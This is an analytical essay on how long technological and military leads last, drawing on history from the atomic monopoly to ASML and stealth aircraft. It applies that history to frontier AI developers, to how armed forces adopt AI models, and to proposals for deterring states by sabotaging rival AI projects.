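Budish, Cramton and Shim examined these prices at one-millisecond intervals from 2005 to 2011. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit on each one hardly changed. Trading firms had become more than ten times faster but were competing for the same profits, which the economists estimated at about $75 million a year for this pair of investments. In their model, firms together spend all of these profits on speed. A firm that stopped spending would lose its share to the others.

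AI developers face the same pressure whenever customers switch to the best model. If automation makes all of them twice as fast, each must pay for the chips and agents this requires, but none gains on the others. A developer that leads in September may be second in November despite spending several billion dollars.

The comparison with high-speed trading has limits. A trader who is three milliseconds faster produces almost nothing of value for anyone else, while faster AI development gives customers better models and can enlarge the whole market. Trading speed is also close to a physical limit, because no message can travel faster than light. Finally, a better AI model may help develop its successor, while a fast cable does not help its owner build a faster one. An AI leader could therefore build on its advantage, provided that its rivals cannot use equally good models.

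### A lead that lasted: ASML

The Dutch company ASML is the only company that has sold machines for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In these machines, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Extremely smooth mirrors direct the light onto the chip, because lenses would absorb it. ASML shipped its first machines for chip makers' development lines in 2010, and chip makers began large-scale production with EUV around 2019.

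Japanese researchers, not ASML, showed in the 1980s that EUV lithography could work, and in 1997 Intel and other companies began to fund research on it at American national laboratories. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, also worked on EUV but gave up before they had a machine to sell. ASML carried on for more than a decade before it could earn much from the technology. In 2012 its three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, bought 23 per cent of the company and contributed about €1.4 billion to its research.

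Several things now protect ASML's lead. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML alone, and ASML bought Cymer, the American developer of the light source, in 2013. Thousands of other suppliers make parts to ASML's specifications. A competitor would have to reproduce much of this network, and then find a chip maker willing to risk a production line on an untested machine. The market also has only a handful of customers, so a second manufacturer might never recover its costs.

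Timing also mattered. Adner and Kapoor's 2010 study of lithography, which Lieberman and Montgomery cite, found that companies early with a new generation of machines failed if other firms had not yet solved problems with the masks (stencils that carry the pattern) and resists (light-sensitive coatings). ASML had the money to wait until the rest of the technology was ready. A leading AI developer can face a similar delay if its customers lack the data, staff or procedures to use a more capable model.

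The Dutch government, under American pressure, has also protected ASML's lead by not allowing exports of EUV machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. If the team succeeds, it will have ended ASML's monopoly partly by hiring people who knew how the machines worked, though only many years after ASML began selling them.

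TSMC can own dozens of ASML's EUV machines without learning how to build one, whereas an AI developer's customers can use its model's answers to train another model, and a thief can copy the model itself. The know-how for frontier training is more like ASML's, because it is spread among many people and depends on long experience. But AI developers buy their chips from a few suppliers that also serve their rivals, and Anthropic rents compute from two competitors. The companies with leads like ASML's are further up the supply chain than the AI developers.

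### From months to decades

These durations measure different things, so their average would have no meaning.

| What lasted | Duration |
|---|---|
| Secrecy about how a new product or process works (Mansfield) | about 1 year |
| The fastest link between Chicago and New York | about 2 years |
| Time before later competitors entered, 1967–86 (Agarwal and Gort) | 3.4 years on average |
| A pioneer's market leadership, post-war products (Golder and Tellis) | 5 years (median) |
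| Higher profits for surviving pioneers (Boulding and Christen) | 12–14 years |
| ASML as the only supplier of EUV machines | 16 years so far |
| Samsung as the largest DRAM maker | more than 30 years |

People remember the two longest leads because they were exceptional, and these cases don't show how many companies tried the same thing and failed. The studies of many products are a better guide to what usually happens, and most of their figures are between one and five years.

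Leads in AI may also be better measured in generations of technology than in calendar years. Mobile-phone pioneers kept their advantage for one generation, and experience in making DRAM mostly helped within one generation. Lieberman and Montgomery also cite Digital Equipment Corporation, which led in minicomputers and collapsed when personal computers replaced them. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. If an ordinary lead lasts about one generation, a leading AI developer should expect its lead to last roughly half a year, which is close to the lags of three to seven months behind closed models that researchers have measured.

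The long leads depended on things that rivals could not get by buying the product, at least for many years. ASML had exclusive suppliers and decades of experience with a machine that almost nobody else could build. Samsung could invest the profits from each generation in the next before its competitors caught up. An AI developer could try to follow Samsung by withholding its best model from sale until it had used that model to build the next one. To stay ahead for years, it would have to succeed at this every few months while rivals tried to do the same.

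## From a lead in AI models to military advantage

A company can start using a new model as soon as its training ends, but an armed force first needs access to the model, a secure network to run it on, and connections to its data and weapons. It then has to test the model, work out how units should fight with it, and train them. Rivals use that time to improve their own models.

### From the company to the unit

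The best recent evidence comes from the United States, where the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its three million personnel and contractors access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was the first model available, and officials said others would soon follow. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August, almost nine months after the platform opened. As late as June, Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, had reported that ChatGPT would arrive about eight weeks earlier than it did.

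Security approval takes up much of this time. Before software can run on a military network, officials have to grant an "authority to operate". *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) finds that getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer in the US Army, Navy and Air Force. In the Army, permission for an office network doesn't cover the networks that troops use in the field, which need a separate assessment.

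GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*), partly because it had ordered its staff in March to stop using Anthropic's Claude. Replacing Claude was expected to take about seven months, even though the Pentagon already used such a model and was in a hurry (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

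Data and testing add further delays. Courtney points out that a Navy model trained on sonar recordings is useless to the Army without Army data, which may have different labels and formats. Even if the Air Force has approved a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy must evaluate it from scratch before using it on ships' turbines.

Nobody has measured how long armed forces need to adapt their doctrine (their agreed ways of fighting) to language models. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, gives some idea. The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* describes how slow procurement and protests by Google's employees delayed the project until the data company Palantir took it over in 2019. Years later, Maven was the main way the military used Claude on classified systems, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed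 AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The platform took years to build, but a new model could then be added to it.

The table therefore lists installing a first system separately from putting a new model into an existing one. Only the figure for a first system, three to six months, comes from a published source. The others are rough guesses.

| Step | First system of its kind | New model in an existing system |
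|---|---|---|
| Access (contract and terms of use) | 2–6 months | 0–1 month |
| Secure installation | 3–6 months | 1–3 months |
| Connection to data and weapons | 6–12 months | 0–1 month |
| Testing | 3–6 months | 1–2 months |
| Doctrine and training | 12–24 months | 0–2 months |
| Total, if the steps follow one another | 26–54 months | 2–9 months |

Closed models lead open-weight ones by three to seven months. A military takes far longer than that to field its first AI system, but about that long to replace the model in a system it already has.

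Office work can change faster than this. According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), the Pentagon told Congress in May, when GenAI.mil was only about five months old, that nine writers in an Army corps had used it to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The example is the Pentagon's own, and the order was never tried in a real operation.

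### What the delay does to a lead

The Cipher Brief, an American publication on national security, calls a lead of three to seven months over China "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. But a delay doesn't remove a lead if both sides have it. Suppose the leader's armed forces field a new model *D*<sub>1</sub> months after its developer finishes it, and the follower's take *D*<sub>2</sub> months. If the developers are *L* months apart, the lead in the field is

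*L* + *D*<sub>2</sub> − *D*<sub>1</sub>.

If both armed forces take 24 months to put a new model into service, a four-month lead is still four months when the models reach the troops. If the follower's forces take only 20 months, the lead is gone. When delays are this long, small differences in organisation can matter more than the difference between the models. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted by The Cipher Brief, says that a three-month gap can disappear quickly if the other side is better at putting AI to use.

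An army can also use last year's model while it completes the slow steps of connecting its data, rewriting its doctrine and training its staff, then switch to a better one. So which army finishes these steps first depends little on which country has the leading developer. This is a better reason than the length of the delay to doubt that a few months' lead matters much at present.

Others worry more about how fast AI is advancing than about how slowly armies change. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that defence planning has relied on weapons programmes keeping pace with science. The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically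 take a decade, during which an AI developer can produce many generations of models.

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in a two-year planning cycle. Suppose two countries start level, but only one country's developers begin to progress twice as fast, so that the task length its models can handle doubles every two months. After two years, its models would handle tasks 64 times as long as its rival's, and the rival would have planned its defences against a much weaker opponent. However, this requires the rival to go two years without automating its own research.

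Faster progress also makes slow replacement a bigger disadvantage. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every four months, a force that needs nine months to replace a model is using one that handles tasks about a fifth as long as the newest model can. If the length doubles every two months instead, the fraction falls to less than a twentieth. A country whose developers automate first gains little from its extra speed unless its armed forces learn to replace models faster too.

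### Cyber operations

In cyber operations, most of the steps from a lead in AI models to military advantage are short. Both the weapon and the target are software, a small agency of specialists can run the model on its own computers, and tests quickly show whether an attack works.

The clearest case so far is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company restricted to selected partners in April 2026 because of its potentially disruptive capabilities. The model could reportedly find and exploit thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. By August the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying, was testing it, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. Despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic's products, the agency used the model to look for weaknesses in American military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea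 and Iran. A recently departed senior official compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament".

The agency was therefore working with a restricted model within about four months, less than half the time ChatGPT took to reach Pentagon offices. But the agency was still experimenting, and officials were testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. The tests are good evidence of quick access but weaker evidence of a military advantage.

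Rivals were also close behind. The Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning* reports that a senior US official said within weeks that OpenAI and Google were not far from similar capabilities. By October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. A government with early access to the best hacking model might therefore have about half a year before anyone with enough chips can run a comparable one.

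An attacker can use the months of its lead to break into networks and leave hidden ways back in, which may still work after the lead has ended. Chinese hackers had already penetrated American communications and infrastructure networks before such models existed, in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon operations. A defender can use the same months to find and repair flaws, but has to get the repairs installed everywhere, because an attacker may need only one vulnerable machine. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines are repaired each month, 625 out of 10,000 are still vulnerable after four months.

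A lead could also help with codebreaking, where computers can quickly check a proposed solution. Some codes depend on large numbers being hard to factor. Generous and colleagues estimate that a team of six mathematicians might produce one promising idea for factoring them for about a million dollars, while generating and testing a thousand ideas with AI would cost a few hundred dollars. At those prices, AI would be better value even if each of its ideas were a million times less likely to work. The estimate is very rough, and it does not apply if the AI has no chance of success, but it explains why a state might buy compute to search for such a breakthrough and keep the result secret.

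### Weapons that have to be built

A better model does much less for a country that needs more drones. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed several types of drone designed to fly alongside fighter jets. According to the Indian Express, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind China's, although American companies had the best AI models. The American firm Anduril started making similar drones in Ohio in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, but its factory still has to produce enough of them to matter in a war.

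AI may shorten the design of a weapon, and better software may improve existing ones, but it still takes time to build factories, obtain materials and train workers. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief critical of the race with China, notes that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations. A few months' lead in language models does little to offset this manufacturing advantage.

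Weapons in the field often can't use the best models. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows access only through the cloud, and an enemy would try to cut that connection in a war. A drone that has to work alone needs a model small enough to run on board, and even models that fit on a consumer graphics card can be up to a year behind the frontier. Open-weight developers publish models of that size, so much of the leading developer's advantage doesn't carry over to the software on the weapon.

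### The American strategy

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth tried to shorten the delays with a strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the name President Trump has given the Department of Defense by executive order. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered seven projects, each with a single leader and a first demonstration within six months. One is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking targets. Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", which is conceivable only if the weapon is software.

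The department also wants to install the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It created a board that can waive rules not set by law, and officials who refuse a request for data must now justify the refusal within seven days. Courtney welcomes much of this, but objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay. He wants a standing procedure that lets one service accept a model that another has approved. Congress, meanwhile, has added security and assessment requirements, so officials have to be more thorough while also working faster.

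The department's 30-day target is ambitious compared with an authorisation process of three to six months, but the 30 days start only at public release. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, its researchers will have had it for four months by the time the armed forces get it, even if the department meets its target. To benefit from the part of a lead that comes from unreleased models, a government needs earlier access, as the NSA had with Mythos.

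### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memorandum also requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, wanting assurances that the military would not use Claude for surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it bar contractors as well as its own staff from using Claude. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon had never used this power against an American company.

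Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California struck one down in August as "unlawful retaliation". In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

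Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the remaining designation still in force, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk (reproduced in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider ban than the two limits Anthropic describes.

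A country can therefore have the leading developer while its armed forces don't use that developer's best model. The harm depends on the alternatives. Leading American companies usually overtake one another within weeks, so the Pentagon may lose little in model quality by buying from OpenAI or Google. The months of replacement work and the confusion among its suppliers do more harm. In July the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, and about a month later it told them that they didn't have to do so immediately.

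The Pentagon's worry is reasonable. A commander can't rely on a system that may refuse an order, and a private company shouldn't be able to decide in the middle of a war whether it will refuse. But the dispute gives other developers reason to be wary of military work, and forcing out a leading supplier is a poor way to use a lead in AI. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called it "a strategic gift to Beijing" in The Cipher Brief.

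### Chinese policy

China has tried to get companies' technology to its army faster through "civil-military fusion", a policy that draws private firms into military procurement and joint research. American intelligence agencies say China wants to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. The Cipher Brief concludes that China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first.

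This claim is too strong. The Pentagon has signed its AI contracts without waiting for new laws, and The Cipher Brief's main example of military use of a leading Chinese language model is DeepSeek's role in modernising military healthcare. China's drones are better evidence, but they show strength in manufacturing as much as in AI. Whether the American lead in AI models carries over to military use depends on how long the Chinese armed forces take to install a new model, which nobody outside those forces knows.

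### Using the time before rivals catch up

*How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), which the research organisation RAND summarised in December, assumes that a lead won't last. It expects private firms and universities to make most of the discoveries, which will soon reach America's rivals. It presents the short period before then as Washington's chance to build a lasting advantage. For this, it says, the government would need a "conversion machine", meaning institutions that can foresee and assess breakthroughs and turn them into working defences or weapons before rivals do.

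Using a temporary lead in AI to make lasting gains is a better policy than trying to extend the lead. A new method of codebreaking will eventually spread, but a country that learns of it first can replace its own vulnerable codes and read its rival's messages until the rival replaces its codes too. The country's repaired networks will still be protected against the method after the lead ends. Most of the preparation has to come before the breakthrough, because a government that starts hiring testers and connecting databases afterwards will use up the whole lead on these slow steps.

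Even a well-organised government may gain less than it hopes. Matan Chorev, who directs RAND's research on global risks, argues in *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (RAND, 2026) that both the United States and China will find it harder than they expected to turn advantages in AI into dominance. They will still depend on other countries for resources, inputs and markets. If a government openly announces a plan to turn a brief lead into a lasting one, rivals also learn how long they have to stop it.

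### When a rival expects to fall behind

Chan and colleagues warned that a state might strike first if it expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI, as did Katzke and Futerman. A simple model shows when this would make sense. Suppose a follower values its present position at 50, and would value its position at 10 if the leader achieved dominance. If the follower thinks this will happen with probability *q*, waiting has an expected value of 50 − 40*q*. If acting now would stop the leader but leave the follower worse off by *c*, the follower gains by acting when *c* is less than 40*q*.

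If acting means war, with a loss of 30, the follower should wait unless it thinks *q*, the probability that the leader becomes dominant, is above 75 per cent. If it can secretly sabotage the leader's training runs with a loss of only 2, it gains by acting whenever *q* is above 5 per cent. But if the sabotage has a one-in-five chance of starting that war, the expected loss is 8 and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. The leader can't reliably remove the motive by promising not to use its advantage, because nobody could hold it to the promise once it was dominant. Slow adoption reduces the danger, because a follower that sees the leader's army struggling to install new models has time to catch up peacefully, though it has less time in cyber operations.

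In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state sought sole control, its rivals would disable its project. They could start with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. The main danger sign, in their view, is fully automated AI research, which they distinguish from today's AI-assisted work.

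Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe states are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are easy to attack and hard to protect. To make it more stable, they want governments to tell one another what would provoke each kind of response, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection.

The scheme requires rivals to know what is happening inside a laboratory. Intelligence officers can count drones on a factory line, but a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to develop the next model. Spies could find out more, but even METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, thought the acceleration might be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. A foreign government with worse information could easily attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

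It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Automation has spread gradually, from a few tasks to about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by the company's own ratings, and no single step would have justified a war. A leader could continue in small steps until rivals could no longer stop it. Governments could agree on a limit, such as a ban on research without people directing it, but they would then have to decide whether a person who approves everything a model proposes counts as directing the research.

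Escalation is the most serious problem. The data centres that train models also serve hospitals, banks and perhaps armed forces, so an attack on one could look like the start of a wider war. Secret sabotage is less provocative but deters less, because large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. A company that blames a faulty chip will restart from its last saved version without learning that anyone has threatened it. If it does suspect an attack, it may blame the wrong country. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution among the ways AI could make deterrence fail.

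Sabotage may also delay a developer only briefly, since the developer can keep copies of its models and methods in several places. The attacker would then have to choose between repeating the attack and launching a more destructive one, which gives it a reason to strike hard the first time. Clear communication would help, but the protocol that the United States and China discussed in May was meant to keep powerful models away from non-state groups and did not cover attacks on each other's laboratories.

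## How long technological leads lasted between states

The fear that a rival might strike first assumes that a lead in AI could give one state control over the others. The usual precedent is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949. The United States gained less from that monopoly than many Americans had hoped, and no AI developer is known to have a lead close to four years.

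### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. A CIA report dated three weeks after the Soviet test still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

For most of its atomic monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The stockpile stood at 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

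The monopoly also gave the United States little bargaining power. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's atomic energy commission, proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activities, with inspections and with punishments that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

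In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber used against Hiroshima, although these could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted another ten months, until the Western powers had shown that they could supply the city by air. Fear of the bomb did not prevent the blockade, though it may have kept Soviet forces from shooting at the transport planes.

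Espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and several other spies gave the Soviet Union detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that this saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It still had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium, and its first production reactor started only in June 1948.

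The United States kept its lead in nuclear weapons after it lost its monopoly on them. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, three years before the Soviet Union tested a comparable one, and by 1955 it had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. By then, however, the Soviet Union could strike back if attacked.

In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner treats this history as a model for AI. He argues that the United States used its nuclear lead to get other states to accept limits on the spread of the bomb, offering help with peaceful nuclear energy in return. He wants democracies to do the same with superintelligence. But the dates fit this argument poorly. The United States sought controls during its monopoly, through the Baruch Plan, and failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when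 five states had the bomb, and the United States had negotiated it with the Soviet Union.

### HMS Dreadnought

At the start of the twentieth century, Britain had the world's largest battle fleet and five decades of experience building modern warships. In December 1906 it commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a fast battleship driven by steam turbines and armed almost entirely with heavy guns. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) credits this type of ship with the firepower of two or three older battleships.

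The dreadnought made every older battleship obsolete, and Britain had more of them than any other country. According to Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, this eliminated Britain's advantage and gave Germany an opportunity. If one dreadnought is worth three older ships, a navy 21 older ships behind can catch up by building seven dreadnoughts, as long as the leader builds none in the meantime.

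Germany's first dreadnought entered service in October 1909, less than three years after the British one. Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany needed three to five years to copy the technology, despite a poor start. German shipyards had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905, and the head of the navy had obstructed research on turbines. By 1910–11 German companies were making modern turbines without foreign help. Six inches of armour from the German firm Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells hit their targets, against 2.3 per cent of German ones.

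Britain's lead in battleship design ended within a few years, but it stayed ahead by building more ships. At Jutland it had 28 dreadnought battleships to Germany's 16. Britain's advantage in shipyards and money lasted through the war.

Britain had good reason to build HMS Dreadnought, even though the ship made its older fleet less valuable. Japan and the United States had the idea first but built more slowly, according to The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). If Britain had held back, its older ships would have lost their value anyway, and another navy would have had the first replacement. A leading AI developer could face the same problem if automated research finds a training method so different that the developer's existing tools and records of past runs are of little use. Leaving the method unused would protect their value only until a rival found it too.

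### Allied codebreaking

Polish mathematicians first broke Germany's Enigma cipher machine in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. From 1940 until Germany's defeat in 1945, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many of the German messages encrypted with Enigma, though with gaps. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to its submarines' machines, and for about ten months Bletchley could hardly read the submarines' messages.

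The decrypted messages helped the Allies steer convoys around waiting submarines and check whether Germany believed the false plans they had spread before the Normandy landings. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history, thought the war would have lasted two to four years longer without this intelligence. Nobody can test this estimate, and the atomic bomb might have ended a longer war anyway.

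This lead depended on Germany's trust in Enigma. To protect it, the Allies told few people and tried to give the enemy another explanation for their successes. Before attacking a supply convoy they had read about, they might send an aircraft to fly over it in plain view. They also had to let some opportunities pass. If each use of the intelligence has a 2 per cent chance of giving the secret away, codebreakers can expect about 50 uses before the secret is out. A cover story that reduces the chance to half a per cent raises that to about 200.

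The German navy also secretly read much of the Allied convoy cipher until June 1943, so for over a year each side was reading the other's messages while trusting its own codes.

An AI developer can also keep its methods secret, but secrecy does less to protect its lead. Germany left its codes largely unchanged because it did not know they were broken, whereas rival AI developers keep improving their models whether or not they know what the leader is doing. The comparison fits better where a government uses AI to break codes or enter networks, because the government can keep its access until the target notices, even if the target has an equally good model.

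### Stealth and precision weapons

A stealth aircraft has a shape and coatings that send very little radar back to the enemy. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published part of the theory in 1962, and engineers at the American company Lockheed used it in the 1970s to calculate how a shape would reflect radar. Their work led to the F-117, which entered service in 1983. No other country had a stealth aircraft of its own in service until China's J-20 in 2017, 34 years later.

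Knowing the theory was only a small part of the work. Gilli and Gilli report that three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch could make the F-117 visible to radar. The aircraft was also too unstable to fly without software that made constant small corrections, and that software drew on more than twenty years of work.

F-117 stealth aircraft bombed Baghdad in 1991 without a loss. The US Air Force said that 80 per cent of their bombs had hit, but congressional auditors later put the figure at 41 to 60 per cent. In 1999 a Serbian unit shot down an F-117 with a missile system designed around 1960. It was the only F-117 ever lost in combat, so the advantage remained large, but the Serbian unit had not needed stealth technology to shoot it down.

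The American lead has since narrowed. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 still inferior to the F-22, which entered service in 2005, and The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) reported that China also lagged in engines and aerospace software. China has now built more J-20s than the United States has F-22s. In December 2024 it flew two new tailless combat aircraft, three months before the United States announced its own next fighter. Nobody knows how any of these aircraft would perform in a war.

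Precision weapons also gave the United States a lead of decades. American aircraft first used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam in 1968, and in 1972 used them to bring down a bridge that had survived years of ordinary bombing. China began to field accurate conventional missiles in large numbers only in the 2000s. The Diplomat considers precision weapons a better modern counterpart to the dreadnought than stealth is, because they, like the dreadnought, combined existing technologies in a new way. It adds that China seems to have mastered precision weapons better than stealth.

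### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a decisive technological lead. He puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He suggests that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

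One way to check the figure of 20 to 30 years is to compare the dates when each side's equipment first entered service in the country that developed it.

| Coalition equipment | Iraqi equipment | Coalition's lead |
|---|---|---|
| M1A1 tank (1985) | T-55 tank (1958) | 27 years |
| M1A1 tank (1985) | T-72 tank (1973) | 12 years |
| F-15 fighter (1976) | MiG-29 fighter (1983) | −7 years |
| F-117 stealth aircraft (1983) | None | No Iraqi equivalent |

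Aschenbrenner's figure fits the older tanks that made up most of Iraq's force, but not those of its best units, which also did badly. On 26 February, an American troop with M1A1s destroyed about 28 Iraqi tanks, many of them T-72s, in 23 minutes without losing a tank.

Technology explains only part of the coalition's easy victory in the 1991 Gulf War. American marines attacked in M60 tanks, a design from around 1960, and also had few losses. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that the coalition won so easily because it used advanced weapons against an army that made basic mistakes, such as preparing its positions badly and failing to post lookouts. The coalition had also bombed Iraqi forces for 38 days before the ground attack. A more skilful opponent with the same equipment would probably have lost too, but the coalition would have had much heavier losses.

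Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is more than ten times the usual speed. At exactly ten times, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 ordinary years, but a lead of one year would equal only 10. The four months by which closed AI models lead open-weight ones would equal just over three years. For those four months to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast as usual.

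That speed would have to apply to getting weapons into the hands of troops. The coalition had built thousands of its tanks and aircraft and trained with them for years. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove much of this delay, though he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction there will be. His conclusion follows if both research and production speed up more than tenfold. Today's partial automation, which may have made one company about 1.7 times as fast at improving its models, is far short of that.

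Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces by finding its submarines, infiltrating its bases with tiny drones and improving missile defence. He cites a recent precedent in Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent. Had the missiles been nuclear, three would still have got through. The leading state would need to be sure of stopping almost every missile before it could attack a nuclear power as the coalition attacked Iraq.

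Even in Iraq, victory on the battlefield had limited political results. The coalition freed Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein remained in power for another 12 years.

### Who can afford to follow

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of new ways of fighting depends on whether states have the money to buy or build the technology and organisations able to change how they recruit, train and operate.

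Nuclear weapons are expensive but require comparatively little reorganisation, so a state that can afford them can adopt them. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require a navy to learn a new kind of warfare. Britain pioneered them during the First World War, but by the Second the Japanese and American navies used them better. Suicide attacks cost almost nothing, yet established armed groups often kept to the methods they knew. According to Horowitz's dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*, a state that cannot adopt an innovation can instead counter it, form alliances or move towards neutrality.

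The organisational half of the theory is hard to test. Horowitz measured the flexibility of terrorist groups by their age, and critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argued that size would be a better measure. If researchers can choose the measure after they know who adopted an innovation, the theory can fit almost any outcome.

The theory predicts different outcomes for AI developers and armed forces. Automating AI research requires enormous spending on compute, but an AI company has few established practices to change, and its customers help to pay. The theory therefore predicts that the few developers with enough money will automate soon after one another and leave everyone else behind. Armed forces find reorganising harder than buying the technology, so the military lead is expected to go to whichever country changes its training and operations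 first, even if its models are slightly worse. The short lags between leading developers and the delay before their models reach the Pentagon both fit these predictions.

### What makes a weapon hard to copy

Germany could copy the dreadnought within five years, but China was still struggling to develop stealth fighters two decades after it started. Andrea and Mauro Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. They argue that imitation is quicker than invention only if the imitator already has most of the necessary skills, laboratories and factories, and the inventor's know-how spreads easily.

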